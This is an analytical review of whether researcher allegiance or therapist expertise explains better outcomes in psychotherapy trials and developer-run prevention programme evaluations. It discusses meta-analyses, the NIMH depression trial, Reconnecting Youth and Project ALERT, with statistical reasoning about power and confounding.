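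Zimmerman compared 19 matched pairs of trials by researchers with opposing allegiances, and had the same difficulty with skill. But he measured allegiance in a new way, by searching the web for signs of researchers' preferences instead of relying on how enthusiastically they had written up the trial in question. This is an improvement, but he searched after the trials, and a researcher's online profile may partly reflect which therapies had worked well in her trials. The pattern he expected from bias appeared in five of the seven strong matches and five of the 12 weak ones. Closer matching should make such a pattern easier to see, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance.

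### When the same therapists deliver both treatments

Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, looked at 39 trials published between 1986 and 2011 in which the same therapists gave both treatments. Most tested some form of cognitive or behavioural therapy, often against supportive therapy. Raters scored the researchers' allegiance to each treatment from 0 to 3, and the team subtracted the lower score from the higher. Each point of difference was associated with an extra 0.10 standard deviations in favour of the preferred treatment (interval 0.05 to 0.15). None of these trials had been in Luborsky's sample, so the result is largely independent confirmation of the association.

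This crossed design controls for the therapists' general ability, but they may still have had much more practice in one treatment than in the other. About two-thirds of the reports did not describe the therapists' training in each treatment, and 72 per cent did not describe their experience of each. Where the information was available, therapists had more training in the treatment the researchers favoured in five trials, and more experience of it in five. Patients in six trials received a larger dose of the favoured treatment.

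Therapists can also have preferences, but only one of the 39 trials had measured them. Five more had tried to recruit therapists with balanced views. The report of one trial for post-traumatic stress disorder acknowledges that all the therapists were oriented towards cognitive behavioural therapy and, in the other arm, had to use methods they considered ineffective. Of the 27 trials that reported checking adherence, only one found a problem, but Falkenström and colleagues doubt that such coarse measures detect a lack of enthusiasm.

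They expected researcher allegiance to matter less in trials that controlled for therapists' preferences, but they could not test this. The six trials that had tried to control for them all had a researcher-allegiance difference of zero, while the other 32 in this analysis averaged 2.1 points. There was therefore no trial in which a researcher favored one treatment and also tried to control for therapists' preferences, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether such control would have helped. The six trials were also not very diverse, since four had Shapiro or Barkham as first author.

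The allegiance scale raises another doubt, because a treatment could earn two points if the authors cited evidence that it worked and three if they cited research showing that it was superior to another treatment. A therapy that really is better will tend to have such research behind it and to do better in the next trial. Some of the 0.10 per point could therefore reflect true efficacy, especially since many of the rivals were supportive therapies that the researchers may have included only as controls.

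### Mixed and null results

Adjusting for allegiance sometimes makes a therapy's advantage disappear. According to Maddox and Berle, a meta-analysis found mindfulness-based treatments superior to other evidence-based treatments, but a 2020 re-analysis by Goldberg and Tucker found no superiority in trials where allegiance was absent or balanced. Cuijpers and colleagues concluded in 2012 that non-directive supportive therapy for depression was as effective as other psychological treatments once they controlled for allegiance.

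In a 2010 meta-analysis of cognitive behavioural therapy, by contrast, Tolin found that allegiance had no significant effect on outcome and that the therapy kept its advantage after he controlled for allegiance. This result supports a true difference more strongly than the loss of the advantage would have supported bias. If researchers favour a therapy because it works, or deliver the therapy they favour more skilfully, adjusting for their allegiance also removes the contribution of efficacy or skill. An advantage that survives the adjustment must come from something the allegiance scores did not capture, though that could still include bias or skill.

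Maddox and Berle's own result was null. Among the 17 trials that compared cognitive processing therapy with an active treatment, each additional point of allegiance was associated with an extra 0.07 standard deviations in the therapy's favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.19. For all 20 trials, the interval was −0.02 to 0.26. Falkenström's estimate of 0.10 falls within both intervals, although the two teams used different scales, so their points are not equivalent. Maddox and Berle say their findings give confidence that the benefit comes from the therapy itself. That conclusion is too strong for 17 trials, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

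They suggest that the therapy's structured manual may protect it from allegiance bias. If so, skill might be part of the reason, because a clear manual should help an outsider deliver the treatment nearly as well as its inventor. It would also leave an enthusiast less room to improve on the protocol. Their data cannot distinguish these possibilities or show that the manual made any difference.

Schünemann and colleagues come closest to studying allegiance and delivery together. They re-examined 50 studies comparing humanistic therapies, which stress an empathic relationship and the patient's own experience, with other psychotherapies. The studies came from an official German evaluation that had judged humanistic therapy not to be evidence-based. They suspected that researchers who preferred other approaches had delivered humanistic therapy poorly as a control condition. Only about half the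 humanistic treatments were bona fide, and in most studies the researchers showed no allegiance to humanistic therapy.

In studies whose researchers had an allegiance against humanistic therapy, the other treatments were ahead by 0.32 standard deviations on symptoms at the end of treatment. In the remaining studies the lead was 0.13, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .14). At follow-up the leads were 0.37 and 0.16, and the difference was just significant (p = .04). Allegiance also predicted results for interpersonal problems, based on only nine studies. For general functioning and quality of life, the estimates were in the same direction but not significant. The quality of the treatments' design and monitoring explained the results no better than allegiance did. Bona fide status predicted results for one outcome out of five, and adherence to the humanistic treatment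 predicted none. The team acknowledges that it ran many tests, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

To make these studies comparable, the table gives the extra advantage, in standard deviations, that went with allegiance. For the two studies that reported an effect per point, that effect is multiplied by the average difference in allegiance, which was 2.1 points among trials that did not control for therapists' preferences and 0.88 points among the 17 trials of cognitive processing therapy.

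| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Extra advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragioti and colleagues | Psychotherapy against controls | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Falkenström and colleagues | Two treatments, same therapists | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Maddox and Berle | Cognitive processing therapy against active treatments | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.17 |
| Schünemann and colleagues, end of treatment | Humanistic against other therapies | 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.43 |
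| Schünemann and colleagues, follow-up | Humanistic against other therapies | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |

The positive and null results are more consistent than the studies' conclusions suggest. All five intervals include 0.15, and the studies differ mainly in whether they had enough trials to exclude zero. An effect of this size would not make a useless therapy look excellent, but it could easily determine which of two good therapies appears better. For example, Schünemann and colleagues cite a large review by Elliott and colleagues in which humanistic therapy did worse than cognitive behavioural therapy by only 0.13.

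According to a summary of the latest analysis, *Is there an allegiance bias on the efficacy of systemic therapy?* (2026), allegiance influenced the apparent efficacy of systemic therapy in trials with children and adolescents. In trials with adults, the risk of bias from the studies' methods influenced it instead.

### How rarely authors disclose allegiance

Readers could allow for allegiance more easily if authors declared it. Dragioti and colleagues examined 146 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database and journals with high impact factors. They identified 793 trials by allegiant researchers, of which 25, or about 3 per cent, disclosed the allegiance. The coders counted even a fuller description of one treatment as weak allegiance, so some authors may have felt they had nothing to declare. But the definition also covered authors who had invented the therapy and trained the therapists.

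The meta-analyses were only a little better. Of the 146 meta-analyses, 25 mentioned their own authors' allegiance or that of the trials they reviewed, and six made a proper attempt to control for it. Most did make other disclosures, as 107 had a declaration about other interests and 108 named their funding sources. Apparently, most authors did not consider allegiance an interest, and neither did the journals in their forms.

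Reviewers often had an allegiance too. The survey found evidence of it in 56 meta-analyses, and in 50 of these at least one author had also worked on an allegiant trial that the meta-analysis included. These authors know the trials well and may notice flaws that an outsider would miss, but they also select and score the trials, including their own.

### What correlations between trials cannot settle

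A research team that believes in a therapy has usually also trained in it, knows the people who teach it, and has chosen a comparison that suits its research question. Because allegiance is not randomly assigned, its correlation with outcome could come from the belief itself or from any of these other factors. Berman and Reich's warning that allegiance is a potential confound applies to every estimate in the table.

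The natural remedy is to measure skill as well and enter it in the same regression as allegiance. Schünemann and colleagues coded both but tested them one at a time. They also found that allegiance was associated with whether the humanistic treatment was bona fide, so the two would have been hard to separate. If skill and allegiance had a correlation of 0.9 across trials, a meta-analyst would need about five times as many trials to estimate the separate effect of either as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. In Falkenström's sample, researchers' neutrality and control of therapists' preferences overlapped almost completely, so the model would not run, and more trials with the same pattern would not have helped.

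Poor measurement can also make the regression misleading. Suppose skill accounts for the whole allegiance effect. If the adherence scores measure skill badly, adjusting for them will remove only part of skill's influence. The allegiance score will reflect much of the rest, especially if training and supervision count towards it. The analyst will then report that allegiance still matters after controlling for skill, when the allegiance score was the better measure of skill. The opposite mistake can occur if belief accounts for the effect and the reprint scores measure it badly. The regression may then attribute belief's effect to checks on treatment integrity, because impartial teams are more likely to carry them out.

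To separate the effects of expertise and allegiance, researchers need trials in which one is present without the other, such as trials run by expert teams with no stake in the result or by enthusiasts with little training. Few trials of either kind have been published. More trials by people who both believe in a therapy and practise it well would make the estimate of the association more precise, but would not clarify its cause.

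## Psychotherapy trials in which skill or allegiance differed between sites

A trial that runs at several sites can help separate the effects of skill and allegiance. All the sites follow the same protocol and randomly assign patients to the same treatments, but they may have different leaders, or therapists with different amounts of experience. If medication beats therapy at one site but not at another, the difference is due to chance or to something about the sites.

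Statisticians call this pattern a site-by-treatment interaction, which means that the difference between the treatments depends on the site. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients at the first site improve, whether they receive medication or therapy. If 45 per cent improve with each treatment at the second site, there is no interaction, and the second site's patients may have been harder to treat. If 60 per cent improve on medication at the second site but only 45 per cent improve in therapy, there is an interaction, and one possible reason is that the therapists there were less skilled.

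### The dispute over the NIMH depression trial

The best-known argument of this kind concerns a trial sponsored by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). The trial, which finished collecting data in 1984, compared cognitive therapy, interpersonal therapy, the antidepressant imipramine and a placebo pill at three research sites. Elkin and colleagues reported in 1989 that neither psychotherapy was clearly worse than medication across the whole sample. But their later analysis found that medication worked better than cognitive therapy for the more severely depressed patients, and American treatment guidelines came to recommend medication for such patients largely because of this trial.

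In 1996 Jacobson and Hollon accepted that medication had done better, but said there were reasons to doubt that all three sites had delivered cognitive therapy adequately. They cited the 1989 report, which said that patients in cognitive therapy at one site had done extremely well, with average scores close to those of patients on imipramine, and that interpersonal therapy had done similarly well at another. *Cognitive and Behavior Therapy in the Treatment and Prevention of Depression* (2011), by an investigator on a later trial that supported cognitive therapy, adds that the site where cognitive therapy matched medication was the one with previous experience of the therapy. It also concedes that the differences between sites were not significant.

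Klein disagreed in *Preventing Hung Juries About Therapy Studies* (1996). He favoured medication, and he and Ross had already tested for site-by-treatment interactions on four outcome measures and found none. Cognitive therapy had done particularly badly at one site on two of the measures, but Klein thought this did not justify further analysis because nobody had predicted which site would do worse. Outsiders could not easily have predicted this, because the investigators had kept the sites' identities secret. Klein called that secrecy scientifically and ethically unwarranted.

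Klein's null result is also inconclusive. The trial had 239 patients in four treatments at three sites, or about 20 patients per treatment at each site. With groups that small, the gap between two treatments would have to differ by roughly 0.9 standard deviations between two sites for the difference to be significant. Cognitive therapy could therefore have done much worse at one site without the test detecting it. But groups of 20 also vary a lot by chance, so good results at one site are weak evidence that its therapists were better.

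In reply to Jacobson and Hollon, Elkin and colleagues suggested instead that medication had done unusually well in the NIMH trial. This would explain why its results differed from those of an earlier trial by Hollon, in which cognitive therapy had done about as well as medication even with severely depressed patients. DeRubeis and colleagues (1999), in *Medications Versus Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severely Depressed Outpatients*, checked this by pooling the original data on severely depressed patients from the NIMH trial and three others. The NIMH medication results were ordinary. The cognitive therapy results were worse than in the other three trials on both depression scales, but each difference fell just short of significance (p = .05), so DeRubeis and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence that cognitive therapy had done worse in the NIMH trial. Even a clear difference would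 not have shown that the NIMH therapists were less skilled, because the trials differed in other ways. For instance, 42 per cent of the severely depressed patients dropped out of the NIMH trial, compared with 15 per cent in one of the others.

Explanations offered after a result is known are weak because one can nearly always be found. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, remark that proponents of the losing treatment can always find conditions that put it at a disadvantage. Their example also involves Jacobson. In a trial of two marital therapies, 38 per cent of couples had divorced four years after behavioural therapy, compared with 3 per cent after insight-oriented therapy. Jacobson argued that the behavioural therapists had paid too little attention to the general clinical skills that the other treatment's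 manual encouraged. He may have been right both times, but he could have made this argument even if the therapists had not been at fault.

Supporters of medication could also use poor delivery as an excuse. Klein notes that Jan Fawcett, who led one of the NIMH trial's training centres, had said publicly that the drug treatment was not optimally conducted. Jacobson and Hollon also took the trial's high relapse rates after cognitive therapy as a sign of poor delivery, while Klein thought the trial might have had different kinds of patients. Klein said the dispute needed an analysis of how closely each treatment had followed its manual, and he knew of none.

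### Equal allegiance and unequal experience

In a later trial, *Cognitive therapy vs medications in the treatment of moderate to severe depression*, DeRubeis and colleagues (2005) tried to make sure that both treatments were done well. They randomly assigned 240 outpatients at the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt University to 16 weeks of medication (120 patients), 16 weeks of cognitive therapy (60) or eight weeks of a placebo pill (60). After eight weeks, 50 per cent of the medication group, 43 per cent of the therapy group and 25 per cent of the placebo group had responded. After 16 weeks, the response rate was 58 per cent for both treatments, although slightly more patients on medication had reached remission (46 per cent against 40).

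Although response rates were equal overall, medication was significantly better than cognitive therapy at Vanderbilt, while there was no significant difference at Pennsylvania. DeRubeis and colleagues thought that differences between the sites' patients and the lesser experience of Vanderbilt's cognitive therapists had both contributed. They concluded that cognitive therapy can be as effective as medication, but that this may depend on a high level of experience or expertise. According to the 2011 article, the Vanderbilt therapists needed extra training and supervision during the trial before their patients did as well as Pennsylvania's.

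This trial supports the expertise explanation more strongly than any other, partly because both sites had a leader who favoured cognitive therapy. Hollon was one of the two leaders at Vanderbilt and DeRubeis one of the two at Pennsylvania, according to Vanderbilt University's *Research challenges current guidelines on treating moderate to severe depression* (2005). Such similar allegiances can't easily explain the difference between the sites. The therapists' experience did differ, and cognitive therapy did worse at the site with less experienced therapists.

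The same allegiance is a reason for caution about the interpretation. According to NJ-ACT's *Cognitive Therapy More Effective than Medication for Moderate to Severely Depressed Patients*, DeRubeis told a workshop for therapists that "The American Psychiatric Association has it wrong" and argued for cognitive therapy as a first-line treatment. He can still make that argument if cognitive therapy did badly at Vanderbilt because the therapists were inexperienced. He and his colleagues deserve credit for reporting the bad result, but they had a reason to prefer this explanation of it.

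Differences between the sites' patients are a serious alternative explanation. In this trial, medication worked better than cognitive therapy for patients who also had a personality disorder, and cognitive therapy worked better for those who did not. Medication could therefore do better at a site with more personality-disorder patients, even if the therapists there were excellent. Researchers can adjust for a characteristic like this because it varies among the patients at each site. Adjusting for the experience of a site's therapists is much harder, because a two-site trial provides only one comparison between an experienced team and a less experienced one, and anything else that differed between Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt could have contributed to the result.

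The size of the trial also limited what it could detect. If each site treated half the patients, the gap between medication and cognitive therapy had to differ between the sites by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, three times the gap between expert and ordinary therapists in the worked example earlier. When a trial can detect only large differences, those it detects tend to be overestimates. The true effect of experience was therefore probably smaller than the one observed, although an effect of 0.6 standard deviations is possible in severe depression.

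A trial in Seattle offers some further support for the expertise explanation. It compared cognitive therapy with medication and behavioural activation, a simpler treatment that encourages patients to take up rewarding activities again. Among the more severely depressed patients, medication and behavioural activation beat placebo, but cognitive therapy did not. According to the 2011 article, the Seattle cognitive therapists began with no more expertise than those at Vanderbilt and did not get the extra training. However, behavioural activation was developed in Seattle, so allegiance could have produced the same ranking. The article warns that few treatments prove as effective elsewhere as in the first trials at the centre that developed them.

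### Contrasting allegiances and common training

The binge-eating trial by Wilson and colleagues compared interpersonal therapy, behavioural weight loss, and guided self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The investigators had different allegiances, but they trained the therapists in the methods used in the trial. Two years later, interpersonal therapy and guided self-help were both significantly more effective than behavioural weight loss, and the treatments' relative results did not differ between sites. The researchers concluded that allegiance bias need not occur in a well-controlled trial with appropriate training.

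Together with the Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt trial, this seems to support the expertise explanation, because results differed between sites where experience differed but not where allegiance differed. However, finding no significant interaction is informative only if the trial was large enough to detect one. The table shows roughly how large an interaction must be for a trial to detect it when comparing two treatments at two sites with equal groups. The third column gives the size that the trial would detect 80 per cent of the time.

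| Patients per treatment at each site | Smallest significant interaction (standard deviations) | Interaction detected 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 33 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the meta-analyses, the allegiance effect is about 0.2 standard deviations. If one site favours treatment A by that much and the other favours B by the same amount, the interaction is twice as large, or 0.4. A trial with 200 patients, three treatments and two sites would have about 33 patients per treatment at each site, and would have only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting such an interaction. An 80 per cent chance would require about 1,200 patients. A null result from a trial of ordinary size therefore rules out a huge allegiance effect, but not one of the usual size.

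Even if there really was no interaction, that would be consistent with both explanations. If allegiance normally acts through biased methods, a careful protocol may have removed the bias. If proponents normally do better because they are more skilled, the common training may have removed the gap in skill. Wilson and colleagues improved the method and equalised the training at the same time, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered.

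They also looked for differences between individual therapists and found none, either in interpersonal therapy or in guided self-help. Training may have made the therapists equally good, or differences in skill may have little effect on these treatments. The second explanation would not be surprising for guided self-help, in which patients do much of the work from written materials.

### Does more skill produce better outcomes?

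Researchers usually test whether skill matters by having raters score therapy sessions for adherence and competence, then checking whether the patients of higher-scoring therapists improve more. In a 2010 meta-analysis of such studies, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found average associations close to zero, with a modest exception for competence in treating depression. These averages count against attributing treatment failures to inexperienced therapists, and DeRubeis's part in reporting them makes them more credible.

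Other reviews also give low averages. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites correlations between competence and outcome of 0.03 to 0.17 from meta-analyses that covered various psychotherapies. A meta-analysis of cognitive behavioural therapy alone found higher correlations, 0.38 for depression and 0.24 for mixed disorders. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found an effect of about 0.1 for adherence in therapy for young people.

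Whether skill could explain the allegiance effect depends heavily on which of these correlations between competence and outcome is right. If the relationship is causal and the proponents' advantage is 0.2 standard deviations, a correlation of 0.38 means their therapists would need to be about half a standard deviation more competent than those delivering the rival treatment, which is plausible for an inventor's team. With a correlation of 0.07, the gap would have to be nearly three standard deviations. The proponents' average therapist would then be more competent than about 998 out of 1,000 therapists like those in the other arm.

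The usual reply is that the therapists in these studies differ too little in skill for its effect to be detected. Researchers often choose talented therapists, train them on practice cases and let them treat study patients only once they are good enough. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of young people with anxiety disorders, every therapist's average score was above the minimum for adequate adherence and competence.

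This reply is reasonable, but it can explain only a limited drop in the correlation. If therapists in trials vary half as much in competence as therapists in general, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as about 0.20. A drop to 0.07 would require them to vary only about a sixth as much as therapists in general. Unreliable ratings would lower the observed correlation further, and raters need several sessions to judge a therapist reliably. Limited variation in competence and unreliable ratings could together hide a real effect of skill, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

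Studies of therapists who vary more in skill should help show whether skill affects outcomes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites work by Branson and colleagues, who found that patients' improvement did not rise steadily with therapists' competence. But the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes, and the least competent tenth had the worst. If skill matters mainly at the extremes, studies of uniformly good therapists would miss its effect, but a comparison between a therapy's inventor and a beginner might detect it.

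Skill may also matter more when a treatment leaves more to the therapist. In *Therapist Experience and Knowledge Acquisition in Internet-Delivered CBT for Social Anxiety Disorder*, patients of experienced therapists improved by 0.98 standard deviations and those of inexperienced therapists by 1.06. The inexperienced therapists logged in more often, an average of 33 times versus 25, so extra effort may have partly made up for their inexperience. But an online programme supplies much of the treatment, and experience may matter more in a conversation with a severely depressed patient.

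The correlation with competence may not be causal. A therapist may look more competent with a patient who is willing and recovering than with one who is hostile or in crisis. Jacobson and Hollon made the related point in *Prospects for future comparisons between drugs and psychotherapy* (1996) that measures of competence must take the context into account. According to the 2011 article, therapists' competence in cognitive therapy for depression has predicted, session by session, how patients' symptoms changed afterwards. This makes it less likely that improvement alone produced the high ratings, although a cooperative patient could still cause both. Ratings are fairer when therapists treat actors who all play the same patient, since every therapist faces the same difficulty.

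### Trials that make skill more equal

Because skill is hard to measure, some researchers try to equalise it before the trial starts, for example by giving less experienced therapists more training. *One year follow-up and mediation in cognitive behavioral therapy* describes a comparison of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT). Nearly all the ACT therapists were new to the treatment, so they received four days of training, while the CBT therapists received two half-days. The ACT newcomers also had twice as much group supervision in their first year on the study. A coder using the allegiance scale in Maddox and Berle's study would give ACT a point for this, even though the extra training was meant to make the comparison fairer.

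In an allegiance-controlled trial, proponents supervise their own treatment. Klein describes a collaboration between Liebowitz, whose centre in New York specialised in medication, and Heimberg, whose centre in Albany specialised in cognitive behavioural therapy. Both centres offered a drug, a placebo pill, group therapy and a psychotherapy placebo. Liebowitz supervised the drug treatment at both centres, and Heimberg supervised the therapy. In a preliminary analysis, neither treatment's results depended on the centre. Klein reports a similar impression from a trial that Liebowitz was running with Foa.

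In this trial, a therapy expert supervised the therapy given at a medication centre, and a drug expert supervised the drug treatment given at a therapy centre. If either treatment had still done worse at the centre that favoured the other, poor supervision would have been a less likely reason, and the centre's attitude to the treatment a more likely one. Klein attributes the lack of site effects to the close supervision, but also suggests that the investigators were more interested in finding out what worked than in proving their own treatment superior. Both explanations may be true, and this design cannot separate their effects.

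Jacobson and Hollon preferred to control for allegiance within each site by having proponents of both treatments work at every site. This makes differences between sites easier to interpret. But one group could still deliver its treatment more skillfully than the other delivers its own, so balancing allegiance doesn't guarantee equal skill.

Devereaux and colleagues argued for expertise-based randomisation in 2005, mainly for surgical trials. In a conventional surgical trial, the same surgeon may have to perform both operations, including one that she seldom does or thinks inferior. An expertise-based trial randomly assigns each patient to a specialist in operation A or a specialist in operation B, and each surgeon performs only her own operation. A psychotherapy trial could likewise randomly assign each patient to a cognitive therapist or an interpersonal therapist, both of whom already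 practise and believe in their own method.

In the crossed-therapist trials that Falkenström reviewed, by contrast, therapists may have had more confidence in one of their two treatments. Limited experimental evidence in *The D*Phase-study* suggests that therapists may deliver a treatment better when they have confidence in it. Expertise-based randomisation lets every therapist deliver the treatment they have confidence in, so allegiance remains but is present in both arms.

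When each treatment has its own therapists, a difference between the treatments may really be a difference between the therapists. The cognitive therapists might be warmer, or have twice as many years of practice. In *A major dilemma in psychotherapy outcome research*, Elkin (1999) drew on the NIMH trial to discuss how hard it is to separate the treatments from the competence of the therapists providing them. She asked researchers to report critical information about the therapists, which is particularly important in such trials.

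Such a trial needs many therapists as well as many patients. Suppose each arm has 100 patients shared among five therapists, and differences between therapists account for 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Each arm's average is then only about as precise as it would be with 51 patients and no differences between therapists. With 20 therapists per arm, each treating five patients, it would be about as precise as with 83 such patients. A new therapy may not have 20 specialists, and those it does have may all have trained with its inventor.

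## Prevention programmes tested by their developers and by others

Criminologists have had the same dispute about programmes that try to prevent crime, drug use and bullying. Petrosino and Soydan (2005) called the expertise explanation the "high fidelity" view and the allegiance explanation the "cynical" view. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, describe the cynical view as the claim that the developers' analysis makes the programmes look better than they are.

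Prevention research has one advantage over psychotherapy research. For several well-known programmes, the developers ran trials and an unconnected team then ran a large one, so researchers can compare the results and ask what else changed between the trials.

### What the pooled trials found

Petrosino and Soydan first reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses. Twelve had checked whether results depended on the evaluator's influence over the treatment, and 11 of those found larger effects when evaluators had more influence. Petrosino and Soydan then analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes aimed at individual offenders or people at risk of offending. They found substantially larger effects when the evaluator had great influence over the treatment. Olds (2009), in *In Support of Disciplined Passion*, summarises the finding as large effects on reoffending in developers' trials and no effects in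 independent replications.

Programmes consistently show better results when their developers are involved in the evaluation, but both allegiance and expertise could explain this. An evaluator who scores highly for influence may also have improved the programme's delivery, just as a researcher who earns points on an allegiance scale for training therapists may have improved the therapy.

Other meta-analyses have found that results depend on how researchers run a programme. In Lipsey's analysis of programmes for juvenile delinquents, the feature that explained the most variance in effects was whether researchers had implemented the programme themselves under optimal conditions. It accounted for an extra 11 per cent. Tobler and colleagues found that the average effect of interactive drug-prevention programmes in schools fell from 0.35 to 0.08 as the number of students in the study increased.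 They thought that programmes were delivered less faithfully at larger scale, but the same pattern would appear if researchers seldom published small trials that found no effect.

Independent trials are also scarce. Holder (2009) wrote that the principal investigator and staff usually design, deliver and evaluate a funded educational programme themselves, and that he knew of few published cases in which independent researchers had successfully replicated one.

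### Eisner's case for taking bias seriously

Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argued that the cynical view, that developers' interests bias their results, deserved a proper test. Some developers own the licence to a programme and earn more if it appears to work. Others may have a career or an ideal invested in it. Such interests could affect their judgement at any stage of a trial without deliberate dishonesty. Eisner argued that if the bias is real, nobody can estimate a programme's true effect without knowing roughly how large the bias is. He also argued that it would draw research money to areas where it makes programmes look promising, give new researchers a reason to copy the practices that produce it, and make the public lose trust in the field.

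He cautiously concluded that the evidence did not rule out a substantial problem. This is a weak conclusion, because poor evidence would also fail to rule one out. He proposed that reviewers study both implementation and signs of bias in how researchers handle trial data, choose outcomes, run the statistics and report the results.

Eisner illustrated the problem with four programmes. The table draws on Olds's account of them.

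| Programme | What it does | Developers' trials | Independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting Youth | Group classes for teenagers at high risk of drug use | Benefits | Harm |
| Triple P | Teaches parenting skills | Strong benefits | Much smaller effects |
| Olweus programme | Tries to reduce bullying in schools | Benefits | Much smaller effects |
| Project ALERT | Drug-prevention lessons in schools | Fewer students started smoking cigarettes or marijuana, but no effect on alcohol | No effect on substance use |

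Four selected examples cannot show how common the pattern is, and Eisner said many successful independent replications existed. He was also connected to one of the examples, since Olds refers to Eisner's own trial of Triple P as the independent one.

Olds, who was defending developers, read 10 randomised trials of Triple P whose authors included its developer. The results were "remarkably positive", but he could not tell exactly who had randomised the families, at what stage of contact with them this was done, or whether the analyses included every family. If families can withdraw after learning which group they are in, those who remain in the parenting course may be the most motivated. Olds suggested that differences in these basic methods might explain why Eisner's results were weaker. This would be a flaw in the developer's trials even if nobody intended it, and better parenting instructors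 would not correct it.

### Reconnecting Youth

The US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration had named Reconnecting Youth a model programme. Independent evaluators then tested it with 1,218 students, aged 15 on average, in two urban school districts. The results were mixed when the classes ended. Six months later, the only effects were harmful. Students who had been offered the programme had lower grades, more anger, and weaker ties to school and to conventional friends, and their friends engaged in more high-risk behaviour.

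According to Olds, the harm increased as the staff delivered the programme more faithfully. Poor delivery might explain a lack of benefit, but not this pattern. If faithful delivery makes the results worse, developers who deliver the programme most faithfully should get the worst results. The high fidelity view therefore cannot explain why the developers' results were better.

The programme itself may do harm. Olds cites evidence that bringing high-risk young people together in groups can make their behaviour worse, and more faithful delivery could mean they spend more time together. Teachers' lack of expertise is another possible explanation, since fidelity ratings may mainly record whether they followed the manual. A teacher might cover every lesson and still lose control of a room full of troubled teenagers, which the programme's inventors might have known how to prevent. This explanation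 is less simple because it requires the ratings to have missed the skill that mattered most.

Olds thinks the developers got good results because their original study was fundamentally flawed. It did not assign students at random, and many more students refused to join the programme than refused to join the comparison group. Suppose each group starts with 100 students, of whom 60 are on course for an average grade of 2.0 and 40 for an average of 1.0, so each group's average is 1.6. If 20 of the weaker students refuse the programme and no one refuses the comparison group, the average of the 80 students left in the programme is 1.75. The programme then appears to raise grades by 0.15 even if it has no effect.

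The developers' result could therefore have been wrong even if no one slanted the analysis. Cynics are right that the good result was unreliable, but the case doesn't show that self-interest was the reason. Olds also blames the agency for recommending the programme to schools without demanding better evidence.

### Project ALERT

The evidence on Project ALERT is more favourable to the high fidelity view. Its developers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran two large evaluations. In the first, in Oregon and California in the 1980s, they randomly assigned whole schools. Teachers gave the lessons, and fewer students started using cigarettes or marijuana.

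*Results of an Independent Evaluation of Project ALERT Delivered in Schools* (St. Pierre, Osgood and Mincemoyer, 2005) reported a trial with 1,649 seventh-grade students in eight Pennsylvania middle schools. The state's cooperative extension service, which runs community education, hired adults from outside the schools to give the lessons, sometimes with teenage assistants. Over two years of lessons and a year of follow-up, the programme had no beneficial effect on substance use, or on the attitudes and beliefs through which it was supposed to work. The team also found no benefits among particular kinds of student, in particular schools or where delivery was better.

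In 2007 members of the team published a second analysis that asked whether the leaders' personalities mattered. Olds reports that when the adult leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident, the programme did affect students' use of cigarettes and marijuana and their beliefs about alcohol. The same was true to some extent of the teenage leaders. On this evidence, whether the programme works depends on who delivers it, and the first trial found no effect because too many of its leaders were unsuitable.

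This finding deserves less weight if the team planned the analysis after seeing the results, and the order of publication suggests that it did. The team first reported the disappointing main result, along with a wide search for exceptions that found none, and published the paper on leaders two years later. Three traits, three outcomes and two kinds of leader allow 18 tests. If the tests were independent and the traits made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 60 per cent. Olds reports several, which is harder to put down to luck. But smoking, marijuana use and beliefs about alcohol tend to go together, so a few unusual classes could have produced them all.

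Olds himself advises new researchers to be sceptical of effects that appear only under certain conditions, especially effects they did not predict. By that standard, the result is weak evidence that the programme works, but a good reason to run another trial that recruits leaders with these traits.

If the result were correct, it would also imply that students with the other leaders probably did worse than students who had no programme, since the average effect was about zero and students with the better leaders benefited. The first analysis had found no sign that better implementation helped, so the high-fidelity view would have to rely on the leaders' personalities instead of how well they delivered the lessons.

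Eisner's *Reply to the comments by David Olds and Lawrence Sherman* (2009) cites the leader analysis alongside a meta-analysis of Triple P. The *Project ALERT* entry in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme ratings, defines "Ineffective" programmes as those unlikely to achieve their intended outcomes.

### Implementation and the timing of independent tests

Olds's main objection is that Eisner gave too little attention to how hard it is to deliver a programme well. Durlak and DuPre (2008) describe how returns diminish as programmes spread. Many communities never hear of an effective programme, only some of those that do are interested, and many that adopt it have trouble implementing it. Olds reports that their review of more than 500 studies found effects two to three times as large for well-implemented programmes as for poorly implemented ones. He also cites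 a review in which mentoring programmes that monitored implementation had effects three times as large as those that did not.

These are correlations. A school that implements a programme well probably has competent managers and a stable staff, so its students might respond better to any programme. Still, if the ratios are roughly right, poor implementation could reduce a developer's effect of 0.30 to between 0.10 and 0.15. A trial that randomly assigned individual students would need about 1,400 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, and about 3,100 for an effect of 0.10. Trials that assign whole classes or schools need more. Even a large independent trial could therefore miss a benefit of this size, and its evaluators could conclude that the programme had failed.

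However, poor implementation cannot explain every gap. Dividing a positive effect by two or three does not make it negative, so the harm in the Reconnecting Youth trial needs another explanation.

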